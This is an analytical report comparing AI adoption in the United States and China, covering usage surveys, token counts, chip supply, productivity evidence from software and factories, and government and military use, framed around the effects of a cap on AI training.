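- Where few users agree to send data, Microsoft mixes the local figure with the world average. If a country's users share data at half the average rate, half of the first number is simply the world average.

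Misra and colleagues warn that their data on China are incomplete. Microsoft's American figures are based on much better data, since Windows is common there and the list includes the main American assistants. Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026) shows the American figure rising from 28.3% in the second half of 2025 to 31.3% in early 2026. IT之家's *微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%，环比增长1%* (2026) gives 33.0% for the second quarter, which ranked the United States 21st worldwide. Even so, the American survey figure is almost twice Microsoft's for the same year. Microsoft seems to undercount AI use in both countries, and to undercount it more in China.

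The survey figures are not directly comparable either. The American 54.6% matches a 2025 survey of adults aged 18 to 64, while CNNIC's 42.8% is a share of China's whole population. CNNIC counts 31 million people aged 60 or over who have used AI. If the users under 60 have the same age mix as internet users under 60, about 450 million of them are aged 20 to 59. China has roughly 800 million people of that age, so about 56% of them would be using generative AI. This rough estimate suggests that people of working age were about as likely to use AI in China as in the United States at the end of 2025.

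These counts don't show how much people use AI. CNNIC reports that Chinese people spent 510 million more hours in AI apps in December 2025 than a year earlier, a rise of 176.7%. That implies a total of about 800 million hours for the month, or 80 minutes per user. Short videos took up about 76 billion hours, nearly a hundred times as much. The AI figure presumably leaves out AI features inside other apps, but the average Chinese user still used AI lightly. In 2026, 76% of users said they used generative AI to answer questions, and 36% said they used it for work summaries, meeting minutes or presentations.

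### Tokens

China publishes a national count of tokens used, but the United States does not. Liu Liehong, head of China's National Data Administration, put daily use at more than 140 trillion tokens in March 2026, up from 100 trillion at the end of 2025 and 100 billion at the start of 2024 (Zhu, *China's Daily Token Usage Jumps 40% in Three Months*). The official total for 2025 was 21.1 quadrillion (CnTechPost, *China's 2025 AI token usage hits 21.1 quadrillion amid exponential growth*, 2026), an average of about 58 trillion a day.

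Most of those tokens must come from firms, software and agents rather than from people chatting. Divided among 602 million users, 140 trillion tokens a day is more than 230,000 each, or a couple of hundred long answers. The Chinese Academy of Engineering (2026) links the rise to the spread of agents.

Agents inflate token counts because they usually reread their earlier work at every step. Suppose an agent takes 50 steps and adds 2,000 tokens of new text at each one. It produces 100,000 tokens of new text but processes 2,000 × (1 + 2 + … + 50), or 2.55 million, in total. A firm that switched from chatbots to such agents could report 25 times as many tokens for the same amount of new text. Its computation would increase by much less, since operators can store and reuse most of the work of reading old text.

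Token counts within China may not all cover the same things. ByteDance's Doubao passed 120 trillion tokens a day in March 2026, according to CGTN (2026). Either that was six sevenths of the national total, or ByteDance and the National Data Administration counted differently. Officials also have a stake in large numbers. Liu has called tokens a "settlement unit" linking the supply of the technology with commercial demand, according to Fortune (2026). Companies that want official favour have a reason to report as many tokens as they can.

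American companies publish totals that cover customers all over the world. Google said in October 2025 that it was processing more than 1.3 quadrillion tokens a month, about 42 trillion a day. Epoch AI estimates that the world was processing about 5 billion tokens a second at the end of 2025, or 432 trillion a day. China's 100 trillion would then have been nearly a quarter of the world total, from about a tenth of the world's AI chips. That is possible if Chinese users mostly run smaller and cheaper models, or if the two counts differ in how they include reread text. A country can therefore lead in tokens while having a large shortage of chips.

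The growth rates are more useful than the totals, and they suggest that computing capacity is starting to limit AI use in China. China's token use rose 40% in the first three months of 2026. According to 王, the country's AI computing capacity rose 177% in the year to June 2026, or about 29% a quarter. If both figures are right, use was growing faster than capacity, and more efficient models and software had to make up the difference.

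The United States also has far more chips per user. A usage rate of 54.6% gives it roughly 110 million working-age users, so its 37 million H100-equivalents amount to one for every three users. China has about 4 million for 700 million users, or one for every 175. American companies use many of their chips to serve foreign customers, but even if they set aside half for that, the United States would have about thirty times as many chips per user as China. China can serve its users today because most of them need little computing power. If a large share of them began to use agents at work, China would run out of chips long before it could serve them all.

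### Paid use

Paid subscriptions are a stricter measure of use, because customers who keep paying presumably find the product useful. The United States has the most paying ChatGPT subscribers, followed by South Korea, according to Microsoft's report on 2025. China has no good comparable figure, because OpenAI does not offer ChatGPT in mainland China and most Chinese assistants are free.

Revenue would understate Chinese use. According to China Innovation Watch, running large workloads on DeepSeek V3.2 costs about 1/25 as much as on OpenAI's GPT-5.4. A Chinese firm using DeepSeek could therefore spend a tenth as much as an American firm using GPT-5.4 and process two and a half times as many tokens. Spending comparisons are most useful between firms that buy the same model, or for tracking one country over time.

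### Factories, robots and the cloud

China's weakness is in business software. Most firms use AI models through cloud services, renting computing power and software over the internet. The research company Canalys estimated that Chinese spending on cloud infrastructure was about $40 billion in 2024, roughly an eighth of the world total. A firm that keeps its accounts, customer records and documents in the cloud can give an AI agent access to them fairly easily, while a firm that keeps them on separate office computers has to organise them first. A firm can reduce this handicap by running an open-weight model on its own server, but someone still has to install the model and connect it to the firm's data.

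China's strength is in factories, where it has about five times as many industrial robots as the United States, partly because its manufacturing workforce is much larger. In 2023 the International Federation of Robotics counted 470 robots per 10,000 manufacturing workers in China and 295 in the United States, so China had only about 1.6 times as many per worker.

Robots are also a poor measure of AI use. Most industrial robots repeat movements that an engineer has programmed, such as welding the same joint on every car body, and need no AI model. But a country with many robots also has many factories with electronic controls and many engineers who can install new equipment, which makes it easier to add AI. Chinese makers are also trying humanoid robots, which need much more AI. Yicai reports that China had more than 400 humanoid robot products in the first half of 2026 and expected to make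 over 100,000 units in the full year. That would still be a small number compared with 2 million industrial robots.

Factory AI mostly needs far less computing power than office AI. A camera system that spots scratches on a phone case can run a small model on a cheap chip beside the production line, while an agent that drafts contracts or writes software usually needs a large model in a data centre. China could therefore use AI widely in its factories without using many of its scarce inference chips, while American firms, which do more office work, would use more of theirs. A cap that freed data-centre chips would help office AI a lot but factory AI little.

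### AI Plus and American adoption policy

The Chinese government set out to speed AI adoption in August 2025 with a policy called "AI Plus". The State Council, China's cabinet, completed the policy document on 21 August and released it five days later. *Deepening the Implementation of the "Artificial Intelligence+" Initiative* (2025), the English translation, covers six fields: science and technology, industry, consumption, public well-being, governance and international cooperation. It also calls for more data, computing power and trained people, and supports open-source AI.

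AI Plus follows a 2015 policy, "Internet Plus", which aimed to move businesses online. The newsletter Geopolitechs reports that some Chinese experts say Internet Plus connected information while AI Plus applies knowledge. The United States Studies Centre describes AI Plus as part of a longer-term plan from 2017, which aimed to make China a world leader in AI by 2030.

Under the policy, use of "new-generation intelligent terminals and AI agents" should pass 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030, according to the Shanghai government's *Initiative on AI hailed as growth catalyst* (2025). Intelligent terminals are devices with AI built in, such as phones, cars and wearables. By 2035, China should have entered a new stage of "intelligent economy" and "intelligent society".

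The targets combine devices and agents in one percentage with no stated denominator. If a phone with a built-in assistant counts, China could reach 70% through ordinary phone replacement. If only agents that do work in firms count, 70% is probably far off. The 2030 target is unlikely to be a share of the whole population, because only 80.1% of people in China used the internet in December 2025. That was 1.5 points more than a year earlier, and at that pace the share would still be under 88% at the end of 2030.

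Consumer use is rising quickly enough to meet a generous version of the 2027 target. The share of China's population using generative AI rose from 17.6% to 42.8% during 2025 and passed 50% by June 2026. Reaching 70% by the end of 2027 would take gains of nearly 7 points every six months, about what China gained in the first half of 2026. But growth usually slows as the remaining non-users become older and less interested. Device use is further behind. In December 2025, only 26.9% of internet users went online with a wearable and 20.8% with a smart-home device. For industry, the most relevant figure is for larger manufacturers, at a little over 30%.

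American policy has no equivalent target. The Trump administration argued in its July 2025 AI Action Plan that slow adoption, especially in large and established organisations, held the country back more than a lack of models did. The plan recommended creating places where firms could try out AI under relaxed rules, and setting standards for fields such as health care and farming. Otherwise the federal government mostly leaves adoption to the companies that sell AI and the firms that want to buy it. Some users have taken up AI quickly as a result, but coverage is uneven. Microsoft's *United States AI adoption shows steady growth, but distribution remains uneven* describes large differences between urban and rural counties. Low trust may also limit adoption. In a 2025 survey by the public relations firm Edelman, cited by Microsoft, 32% of Americans trusted AI, compared with about 67% of people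 in the United Arab Emirates, which has the highest rate of use.

Beijing can order state-owned firms to adopt AI and reward local officials for high figures. That should raise reported adoption faster than American policy can, but some of the reported use will be nominal. American adoption responds more slowly to government, but private firms tend to cancel tools that are not worth the money, which helps screen out nominal use.

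### When models cross borders

Chinese models now have many users outside China. OpenRouter is a marketplace where software developers buy access to models from many companies. Yang reports in *How China overtook the US in AI token usage* that Chinese models passed American ones in weekly tokens on OpenRouter in the first two weeks of March 2026. By July, the top six models in OpenRouter's ranking were all Chinese, including models from Xiaomi, DeepSeek, Tencent and Z.ai.

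The OpenRouter ranking is weaker evidence of Chinese leadership than it looks. OpenRouter's customers are developers who shop around, many of them for the lowest price. Large American firms usually buy directly from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or a cloud company, so the ranking omits those tokens. It also counts use in many countries, including the United States, so a rise in Chinese models' share on OpenRouter can reflect more use of AI by Americans.

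American companies also run Chinese open-weight models on servers they choose. Airbnb's chief executive, Brian Chesky, said in October 2025 that the company relied heavily on Alibaba's Qwen for its customer service agent. Such use benefits an American firm, and the models can run entirely on American chips. If the firm runs the model itself, the tokens it processes may not appear in any public count.

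Free services often attract users in poorer countries. Microsoft estimates that DeepSeek had 56% of the market in Belarus, 49% in Cuba and 43% in Russia in 2025, and that Africans used it two to four times as much as people in other regions. American services are restricted or too expensive in these countries. Microsoft based these estimates on the same limited list of tools as its other figures, and its coverage of Russia is poor.

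For judging a training-only cap, it helps to separate where the user is, where the chips are and where the model comes from.

| Case | User | Chips | Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| An American firm runs Qwen in a data centre in Virginia | United States | United States | China |
| An American developer buys access from DeepSeek, served from China | United States | China | China |
| A Chinese firm runs DeepSeek in a rented Malaysian data centre | China | Malaysia | China |
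| A Kenyan student uses DeepSeek's free chatbot, served from China | Kenya | China | China |

In the first case, China gets some influence over technical standards but little or no money, and the work is done in the United States. In the second and fourth, foreign use takes up Chinese chips that Chinese firms could have used. The Chinese Academy of Engineering describes a growing business of selling tokens abroad in this way. These sales could earn China money, but while chips are scarce they compete with adoption at home.

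American companies also serve AI customers around the world, and in July 2025 Trump ordered the government to promote exports of complete American AI packages, from chips to applications. The popularity of Chinese models abroad therefore does not show which country uses AI more.

### Judging an adoption claim

Suppose a newspaper reports in 2027 that 72% of Chinese firms use AI agents, against 40% of American firms, so that China has met its target and overtaken the United States. A reader can check the claim in six steps:

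1. Find out who answered. A sample of technology managers or large firms says little about the whole economy. If an official asked the question and had a target to meet, expect the answer to be too high.
2. Read the question. "Have you ever used" and "do you use every week" can give answers several times apart. If the two countries' figures come from different questions, set the comparison aside.
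3. Check the denominator. Firms, workers, adults and all residents give different percentages for the same amount of use. Convert both countries to the same group, even roughly, before comparing them.
4. Match the dates. In China the share of people using generative AI more than doubled in 2025, so a gap of six months between two surveys can create or hide a lead.
5. Look for a measure of depth, such as hours, tasks completed or money spent. If 72% of firms use agents but the average firm uses them for an hour a week, their total use could be smaller than that of the 40%.
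6. Ask whose chips did the work and where the user was. Agents that run on rented foreign chips could disappear if export controls tighten.

Where the first four checks fail, a reader should look instead at growth within one country, measured by one organisation in the same way each time. By this measure, use is rising in both countries. CNNIC's figure for China rose by about 7 points in the first half of 2026, and Microsoft's figure for the United States rose by nearly 5 points from the second half of 2025 to the second quarter of 2026.

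## How industrial use turns into output

Wider use of AI makes the United States or China richer or stronger only when the same people and machines produce more goods and services. Political scientists have asked whether countries rise by inventing technologies or by spreading them, and economists have begun to measure how much more people produce with AI.

### Ding's theory of diffusion

In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*, Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, argues that a country pulls ahead when it spreads a general-purpose technology through its whole economy faster than its rivals do, even if somebody else invented it. General-purpose technologies, such as electricity, keep improving, have uses in most industries and make other inventions more useful. The older view was that a country rose by dominating the newest and fastest-growing industries.

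How widely a technology is used can matter more than how much it raises output in any one industry. If a country's leading industry makes up 3% of the economy and doubles its output with the same workers, national output rises by 3%. A technology that raises output by only 10%, but in industries that make up 60% of the economy, adds 6%.

*Jeffrey Ding's Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (Drezner, Wei and colleagues, 2025) summarises and criticises Ding's history of three industrial revolutions. In the first, Britain led because machinery and the factory system spread through many industries. British trade associations supported a large class of mechanical and civil engineers and connected them with scientists and entrepreneurs. In the late nineteenth century Germany had the leading chemists, but the United States became the leading economy by spreading machine tools and interchangeable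 parts and by using basic chemical processes in many industries. In the 1980s Japanese firms dominated consumer electronics, and by the early 1990s Japan's income per head had reached about 85% of the American level. But computers spread further through the American economy, and the United States had the productivity boom of the 1990s.

In Ding's account, the common factor is a broad supply of people with ordinary engineering skill. A few brilliant scientists can invent a technology, but it takes people with that skill to adapt it to each dairy, bank and machine shop. Countries built up the skill in different ways at different times, such as through evening lectures at Britain's mechanics' institutes and, in the computer age, computer science degrees.

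The Soviet Union is a warning that a country can lead in research and invention but lag in putting new technology to use. Ding notes in the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Explaining China's Diffusion Deficit* (2024) that by 1970 the Soviet Union spent a larger share of its income on research than any other country. One comparison of nine fields of technology ranked it first at pioneering inventions and last at adopting them. A 1969 CIA assessment found no major branch of industry where the average Soviet technology matched that of American or Western European firms.

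Ding (2024), in *The diffusion deficit in scientific and technological power*, argues that debates about China's rise give too much weight to inventions, and that China has a "diffusion deficit", meaning it is weaker at spreading new technology through its economy. Chinese firms were slow to take up industrial software, smart sensors and digital factories. China ranked 83rd on an international index of access to information technology, 67 places behind the United States. By Ding's count, only 29 Chinese universities could train average AI engineers in 2020 and 2021, against 159 American ones. Ding's *China's AI Implementation Gap* also cites regulatory obstacles. If Ding is right, a training cap would favor the United States, because competition would shift to adoption, where American institutions are already stronger.

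### Objections, and China's record

Three industrial revolutions are few cases for a general theory, and the winners differed from the losers in other ways. David Kang, one of the book's reviewers, thinks Japan was too small to overtake the United States. China has four times the American population, so it would need only a quarter of American income per head to match the size of the American economy. Ding replies that power depends on efficiency as well as size, and that China's economy is about 65% the size of America's, still below the 71% that Japan's reached. The book also has a statistical chapter covering many more countries, but it tests only whether engineering skill helps computers spread, which is the first half of the theory.

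Xinyue Wei and Etel Solingen ask how anyone could recognise good institutions beforehand. If the proof that a system for training workers succeeds is that the technology spread, the argument risks being circular. Ding accepts that his book doesn't specify which arrangements succeed, and suggests that decentralised systems may respond faster to demand for new skills. Daniel Drezner objects that governments can identify a general-purpose technology only in retrospect. That worry has faded for AI, which already does useful work in programming, medicine and factories. His other objection, that the payoff takes decades, matters more for a cap and comes up again below.

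The evidence on China itself is mixed. The university count includes any university with even one researcher who has published one paper at a leading AI conference, and it gives a university that trains 10,000 engineers the same weight as one that trains 200. The count is also five years old. Coding agents and open-weight models have since reduced the skill a firm needs to get started, although nobody has shown by how much.

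China has also spread some technologies faster than almost any other country. Ding acknowledges two of them, high-speed rail and mobile payment, as exceptions. Electric cars are a third, making up close to half of new car sales in China by 2024. All three require little change from their users. A driver can switch to an electric car, and a shopkeeper can put up a payment code, without changing how anyone works. They are good evidence that China could quickly put AI into phones and cars, but weaker evidence that its firms will reorganise around AI agents.

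Industrial robots are stronger evidence against the diffusion deficit. Ding listed them among the technologies that Chinese firms were slow to adopt, but by 2023 China had more robots per manufacturing worker than the United States. A factory that installs robots has to redesign its production line and retrain its staff, which is the kind of change the deficit is supposed to prevent. The deficit fits China's use of office software much better than its factories.

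### What AI has done to software output

Programming is the best place to check whether using AI raises output, because programmers adopted it early and their tools record almost everything they do.

The first solid results came from code-completion tools, which suggest the next few lines as a programmer types. *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* combined three experiments, covering 4,867 developers, in which companies gave the tool to a random group. Developers using it completed 26% more tasks, give or take 10 points, and less experienced developers gained more. *Who is using AI to code?* (2026), published in *Science*, looked at whole countries and found a much smaller gain. AI wrote an estimated 29% of new Python functions in the United States, but quarterly output rose by only 3.6%. In that study, experienced developers gained but beginners did not.

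Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, help explain the difference between the two results. They followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, the main website for sharing code, and identified when each first used an AI tool. They compared each developer with a similar one from the same week a year earlier, because by 2026 many apparent non-users were using AI privately. They measured output at each stage from typing code to publishing a program. The table gives the effect of using all three generations of tools: code completion, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that work alone.

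| Stage | Output after adoption, compared with before |
|---|---|
| Lines of code written | 17.3 times |
| Commits (saved batches of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for colleagues to review) | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases (versions published for users) | 1.3 times |

MIT Sloan, reporting the study in September 2026, included developers' accounts of doing in minutes what used to take a day. The first rows of the table support those accounts, but releases to users rose only 30%. Demirer and colleagues also checked four large app marketplaces, including Apple's and Google's. More new apps appeared from mid-2025, but use of new apps in the first three months after launch did not rise in any of the four. Either many of the extra apps were poor, or users need time to find good ones. The data exclude software that companies write for themselves,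 which may account for much of the benefit.

He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, studied a mid-sized software firm of that kind. In June 2025 its chief technology officer told engineers to use AI to double, within a year, the number of pull requests they completed. The firm paid for the tools and set no limits on their use. He and colleagues analysed 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers between January 2024 and April 2026.

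The firm met its target after ten months, with the average active developer going from 21.2 pull requests a month to 44.3. The order itself had little effect. Each developer's output rose by about 12% when they started using AI and kept rising with practice. The typical pull request also grew from 35 lines to 61, so developers weren't just splitting work into smaller pieces. Extra working days explained at most a fifth of the gain.

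Some of the doubling would have happened without AI. The main estimate of AI's effect is 1.46 times, after allowing for changes that affected everyone in the same month. Two stricter methods put the average effect at 14% to 18%, and neither result was clearly different from zero. He and colleagues think those methods understate a gain that grows with use. The firm was unusually well suited to AI, so 1.46 is probably near the top of what other firms could expect at the time.

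Human reviewers could not keep up with pull requests, which tripled while the number of reviewers grew by half. Each reviewer's load doubled, and the share of changes that a person looked at fell from 89% to 68%. AI reviewers covered 84% by the end. The share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise, which suggests that quality held up, though this measure would miss problems that build slowly. AI adoption raised output by 44% in projects begun since 2022 but by a statistically uncertain 12% in older ones, and banks, governments and manufacturers run largely on old code.

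The firm's use of computation grew much faster than its output. Between July 2025 and April 2026, monthly spending on the main AI tool rose from $42 to $856 per developer, a factor of about 20, while pull requests per developer rose by a factor of 1.7. AI spending per pull request therefore rose more than tenfold. A country short of chips would struggle to give all its programmers that much computation, but most of the benefit might come from the first, smaller part of the spending.

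### Why the slowest step sets the pace

Suppose a job takes ten hours and AI does 40% of it ten times faster. Those four hours shrink to 24 minutes, the other six hours stay as they were, and the job takes 6.4 hours. The worker is 10 / 6.4, or about 1.6 times, as fast. In general, if AI speeds up a share *p* of the work by a factor *s*, the whole job speeds up by:

1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p* / *s*)

Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law. Even if AI did its 40% instantly, the job would still take six hours, so the gain could never exceed 1.67 times. Extending AI to 60% of the job at the original tenfold speed would raise the gain to 2.2 times. Once AI is fast, a firm gains more from giving it new work than from making it faster.

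If someone has to spend an extra hour checking the AI's output, the job takes 7.4 hours and the gain falls to 1.35 times.

The formula assumes that the same person does every step, but in most firms different people do them. Suppose four people on a team of ten write code and the other six design, review and test it, with each group just keeping pace with the other. If AI makes the four coders ten times faster, the team's output does not change, because the other six are already fully occupied and the extra code waits for review and testing. To get the 1.6-fold gain, the firm has to move more than three of the four coders to design, review and testing, and they need the skills for that work.

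Demirer and colleagues estimated how easily AI's output and the human work that follows it can replace each other. Their estimate of this elasticity of substitution is 0.25, which is low. An elasticity of zero means that two inputs work only in fixed proportions, like left and right shoes, and a high one means that either can readily replace the other. With a value of 0.25, and giving the two inputs equal weight for illustration, doubling the AI's output alone raises final output by 21%. A tenfold increase raises it by 26%, and no larger increase would raise it further than that.

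These limits are not permanent, because AI can take over the slow steps too. The firm that He and colleagues studied handed most of its reviewing to AI within months. But managers had to decide which changes a person still needed to review, and in a hospital or a bank, a regulator might make that decision.

### Factories and the Chinese evidence

The best-known figures for Chinese industry measure equipment rather than output. According to a commentary on interest.co.nz, Chinese factories install around 280,000 industrial robots a year, roughly half the world's total, and buy nearly 60% of them from Chinese makers. The drone maker DJI says its machines spray about a third of China's farmland. These figures show that Chinese firms and farms are willing to buy automation on a large scale, but they don't measure how much more a factory makes with the same workers, so they can't be compared with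 the software studies.

Ding's book attributes 78% of China's growth between 1978 and 2007 to total factor productivity, meaning growth that more workers, machines and schooling don't explain. Kang cites the figure to argue against the book's pessimism about China. Such estimates depend heavily on how economists measure machines and buildings, and a country that starts far behind can grow quickly by absorbing existing technology. Still, Chinese industry took in foreign technology for three decades.

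A production line shows why robots and AI might be worth more together than apart. If a line has three stations that take 40, 50 and 60 seconds per item, it finishes one item a minute. An AI camera that cuts the 50-second inspection to 5 seconds doesn't speed up the line, because the 60-second step is still the slowest. The camera may pay for itself by catching faults early, but if the share of faulty items drops from 4% to 2%, the factory gets only about 2% more good ones. A robot that cuts the 60-second step to 45 raises output by 20%, because inspection is now the slowest step. With both the robot and the camera, output rises by a third.

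China has more robots than the United States and can use them with AI to relieve physical bottlenecks that a language model alone cannot. It also makes much of what American factories would need to do the same. Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* describes China's control of the supply of magnets, batteries and critical raw materials as strong enough to slow American use of robots and other AI devices.

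Chinese firms may, however, find it harder to reassign or dismiss workers. In 2025 a Chinese court ruled against a Beijing company that had replaced an employee with an automated system. Lawfare's *The Political Limits of China's AI Diffusion Ambitions* (2026) reports that a firm in this position must first try to renegotiate the contract, retrain the worker or find them another post. For the ten-person team, such a rule costs little if customers want 1.6 times as much software, since the firm needs all ten people. If customers want only as much as before, 6.4 people can do the work, and a firm that has to keep all ten saves nothing on wages. The Chinese government has set ambitious AI targets but also fears unemployment and protest, and the conflict between the two is likely to grow as adoption does.

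American employers can generally dismiss workers more easily than Chinese employers can, so they should see the savings sooner. Whether the displaced workers then produce something else depends on how fast the rest of the economy hires them.

### When the model stops improving

If the available models stayed the same, firms could speed up their work only up to a limit. In the ten-hour job, a model that can do 40% of the work can make the worker at most 1.67 times as fast, however many chips the country has. Firms below the limit could still gain by adopting the model, learning to use it and rearranging their work.

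A cap on training gives slow adopters time to catch up. Consider two hypothetical countries using a model that would raise output by 20% if everyone used it as well as possible. Each year, the fast adopter closes 30% of its remaining gap to that full gain, and the slow adopter closes 15%.

| Years after the model stops improving | Share of the possible gain, fast country | Share of the possible gain, slow country | Gap, in points of output |
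|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 15% | 3.0 |
| 4 | 76% | 48% | 5.6 |
| 10 | 97% | 80% | 3.4 |
| 20 | 100% | 96% | 0.8 |

The gap widens for about four years and then closes. The fast country keeps the extra output it produced over the whole period, which adds up to about two thirds of a year's output. If better models instead raised the ceiling by 5 points every year, the slow country would never catch up, and the gap would settle at around 17 points because the fast country would always be closer to the ceiling.

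Slow adopters also have an advantage that the table leaves out. The first firms to reorganise around AI make expensive mistakes, and later ones can copy what worked, since working methods are harder to keep secret than model weights. Ding cites an estimate that more than 90% of productivity improvements in rich countries come from knowledge that originated abroad.

A cap might freeze a gap between the two countries' best models, in which case the country with the better model would have more to gain from full adoption. Their economies also differ. Manufacturing makes up about a quarter of China's output and a tenth of America's, so a model that mostly does office work can reach a larger share of the American economy, while improvements in robots would matter more in China.

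The two best studies do not settle how much of the recent gain would have come without new models. Demirer et al. found that developers' gains tracked the dates of major model launches, which suggests that much of the growth would stop under a cap. He et al. found that gains rose with practice, a source of growth that would continue under a cap. But three stronger models came out during their study, and when they tested for the effect of a launch in August 2025, when there was none, they found an apparent effect as large as those of the real launches. They concluded that they could not separate the effect of better models from that of practice.

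The speed of catching up probably matters more than either, and catching up is slow. A firm with every advantage took ten months to double one measure of one kind of work, and barely improved its oldest code. Drezner cites economists' findings that an industry can need a generation to make the best use of a new technology. If whole economies adopt at roughly the rates in the table, a four-year cap would end when the faster adopter's lead was widest. Under a cap that lasted for decades, as MIRI's researchers have in mind, the lead would mostly disappear, and the quality of each country's models would matter more than how quickly its firms adopted them.

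## Use by governments and armed forces

A government may care more about power over its rival than about national income, so a cap that did little to either economy could still matter if it changed what armies, intelligence agencies and police can do. These users need only a small part of a country's chips, and a government can claim that part first. If the United States reserved 2% of its 37 million H100-equivalents for military and intelligence work and China reserved 10% of its 4 million, they would have 740,000 and 400,000. The US lead in chips for this work would be less than two to one, compared with about nine to one overall. These percentages are illustrative, since neither government publishes the real ones.

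### American forces and agencies

The Pentagon's main AI service is GenAI.mil, a portal that opened in December 2025 and gives troops, civilian staff and contractors access to commercial models. *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million 'power users'* (Harper, 2026) quotes figures from James Mazol, a senior Pentagon research official. By September 2026, 1.7 million of the department's 3 million people had used the portal, and about half a million seemed to use generative AI nearly every day. About 80,000 people in the department used generative AI when Donald Trump's second term began.

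Other published counts differ from Mazol's. Constantin (2026), in *The Pentagon's AI platform went from 80,000 users to 1.5 million*, gave 1.5 million daily users in June, three times Mazol's later figure for near-daily use. Graham (2026), in *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*, reported a weekly count larger than the total Mazol gave, in the same week of September, for the portal's whole history. Mazol's half million is the most useful figure because it refers to regular use, though it is still an official's estimate. At that figure, about one person in six uses AI almost daily.

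Much of this is office work. Staff have used the portal to write reports to Congress, according to Hale's *Pentagon officials boast of using AI to generate Congress reports* (2026). DefenseScoop's *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information* (2026) describes a pilot programme, announced in October, that will use AI to help manage the classification of military information.

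Commanders also use AI in war. More than 100,000 personnel use the Maven Smart System, Palantir software that brings together battlefield data. *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) reports that US Central Command used Anthropic's model Claude through Maven in Operation Epic Fury, the 2026 campaign against Iran. This is much stronger evidence of real use than any count of user accounts. But how much Claude added is unclear, because American forces already had the satellites, aircraft and missiles that the campaign needed.

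Contract values are weaker evidence of use. In July 2025 the Pentagon announced agreements worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, but it did not commit to spending the full amount. Spending can also understate use. In August 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each offered their chatbots to federal agencies for a dollar for the first year, so an agency could use them heavily while spending almost nothing. For civilian agencies, the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, counted 282 uses of generative AI at 11 agencies in 2024, up from 32 a year earlier. Each use in that count could be a small trial or a tool that thousands of people use every day.

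Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief AI officer, said in September that the department lacked computing capacity and needed to choose smaller models where they would do the job. In the terms used here, the American military is capacity-bound, even though the United States has around nine times as many chips as China.

### Secret networks and suppliers' terms

One likely reason is that the military cannot simply send secret work to the nearest commercial data centre. It keeps its secret and top-secret networks separate from the public internet, and the chips that serve them need secure buildings and cleared staff. In May 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements with eight AI companies to put their products on classified networks, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). In September, Mazol still described spreading frontier models to those networks as a future step.

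The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which Trump signed in June, gave officials 90 days to draw up a plan for high-security AI computing facilities but provided no money for them. It also ordered agencies to speed up purchasing so that their staff would have models as advanced as the public's. Security testing can delay access by months, as it did for ChatGPT, which joined the list of tools approved for unclassified military work on 31 August, as Tucker reported in *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (2026).

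Suppliers can also limit use. Early in 2026 Anthropic refused to drop its contractual bans on using Claude for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon broke with the company. NSPM-11 then required agencies to ensure, through contracts or other means, that no company could disable, degrade or secretly alter an AI system that the military depends on. It also required them to end contracts, as far as the law allows, with firms that repeatedly act against the policy. Agencies can grant exceptions for up to a year. As of September, the Pentagon expected to finish moving all its classified AI work off Anthropic's models by October, according to *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026). American forces had used Claude in a war and were replacing it within months, for reasons that had little to do with its performance.

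### Chinese governments and the People's Liberation Army

Chinese local governments began using DeepSeek's models within weeks of the release of R1 in January 2025. The best-known case is Futian, a district of Shenzhen, which announced 70 "digital employees" in February. The district said these programs handled 240 kinds of task and cut the time to check official documents by 90%. Other cities made similar announcements. Because the models are open-weight, an office can run them on its own servers without sending citizens' records to an outside company.

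These announcements are good evidence that officials installed the models, but not that the models improved anything. Local officials want to be seen following national policy, and the AI Plus plan includes governance. Futian measured its own results. The central government also seems to have had doubts. In October 2025 the internet regulator and the state planning agency issued guidance on large models in government, in which they warned against wasteful projects and told counties to share the models and computing power of higher levels of government instead of building their own. Sharing would help a country with few chips, since many small offices with their own servers leave most of those servers idle.

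China publishes no figure for military AI users comparable to Mazol's, so researchers rely on the purchasing notices of the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces. *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (2025), by McFaul, Bresnick and Chou of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, covers 2,857 notices of AI-related contract awards from 2023 and 2024. State-owned defence companies and research institutes won the most contracts, but many private firms also won some.

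In October 2025, Reuters reported that it had found about a dozen PLA tenders from that year that mentioned DeepSeek and one that mentioned Alibaba's Qwen. It also described a claim by researchers at Xi'an Technological University that a system using DeepSeek had assessed 10,000 battlefield scenarios in 48 seconds, work they said would take human planners 48 hours. The comparison covers only speed, and nobody outside the project has shown that the plans were any good.

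Tenders and awards show what a unit wanted and which supplier it chose, but not whether the product arrived, passed its tests or reached soldiers who use it. The notices also leave out secret purchases, which probably include the most important systems. A large number of awards could mean that the PLA is ahead, or that hundreds of units are buying small, incompatible products. American evidence is better because it covers regular users and use in a war. China might be using AI more than the public record suggests, but that record is not enough to conclude that China leads.

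### Which state tasks reward more chips

| Task | What more inference adds | What else sets the pace |
|---|---|---|
| Translation and transcription | Little, once a model covers everything collected | Access to conversations and documents |
| Intelligence analysis | More reports and images compared | Satellites, human sources, analysts' judgement |
| Surveillance | More cameras and messages examined | Cameras, records, police to respond |
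| Cyber defence | More systems checked, more often | Staff and money to repair what the checks find |
| Cyber attack | More targets and more attempts at once | Access to the target, and how quickly it is repaired |
| Military planning | More options simulated | Knowledge of the enemy, weapons, commanders' time |

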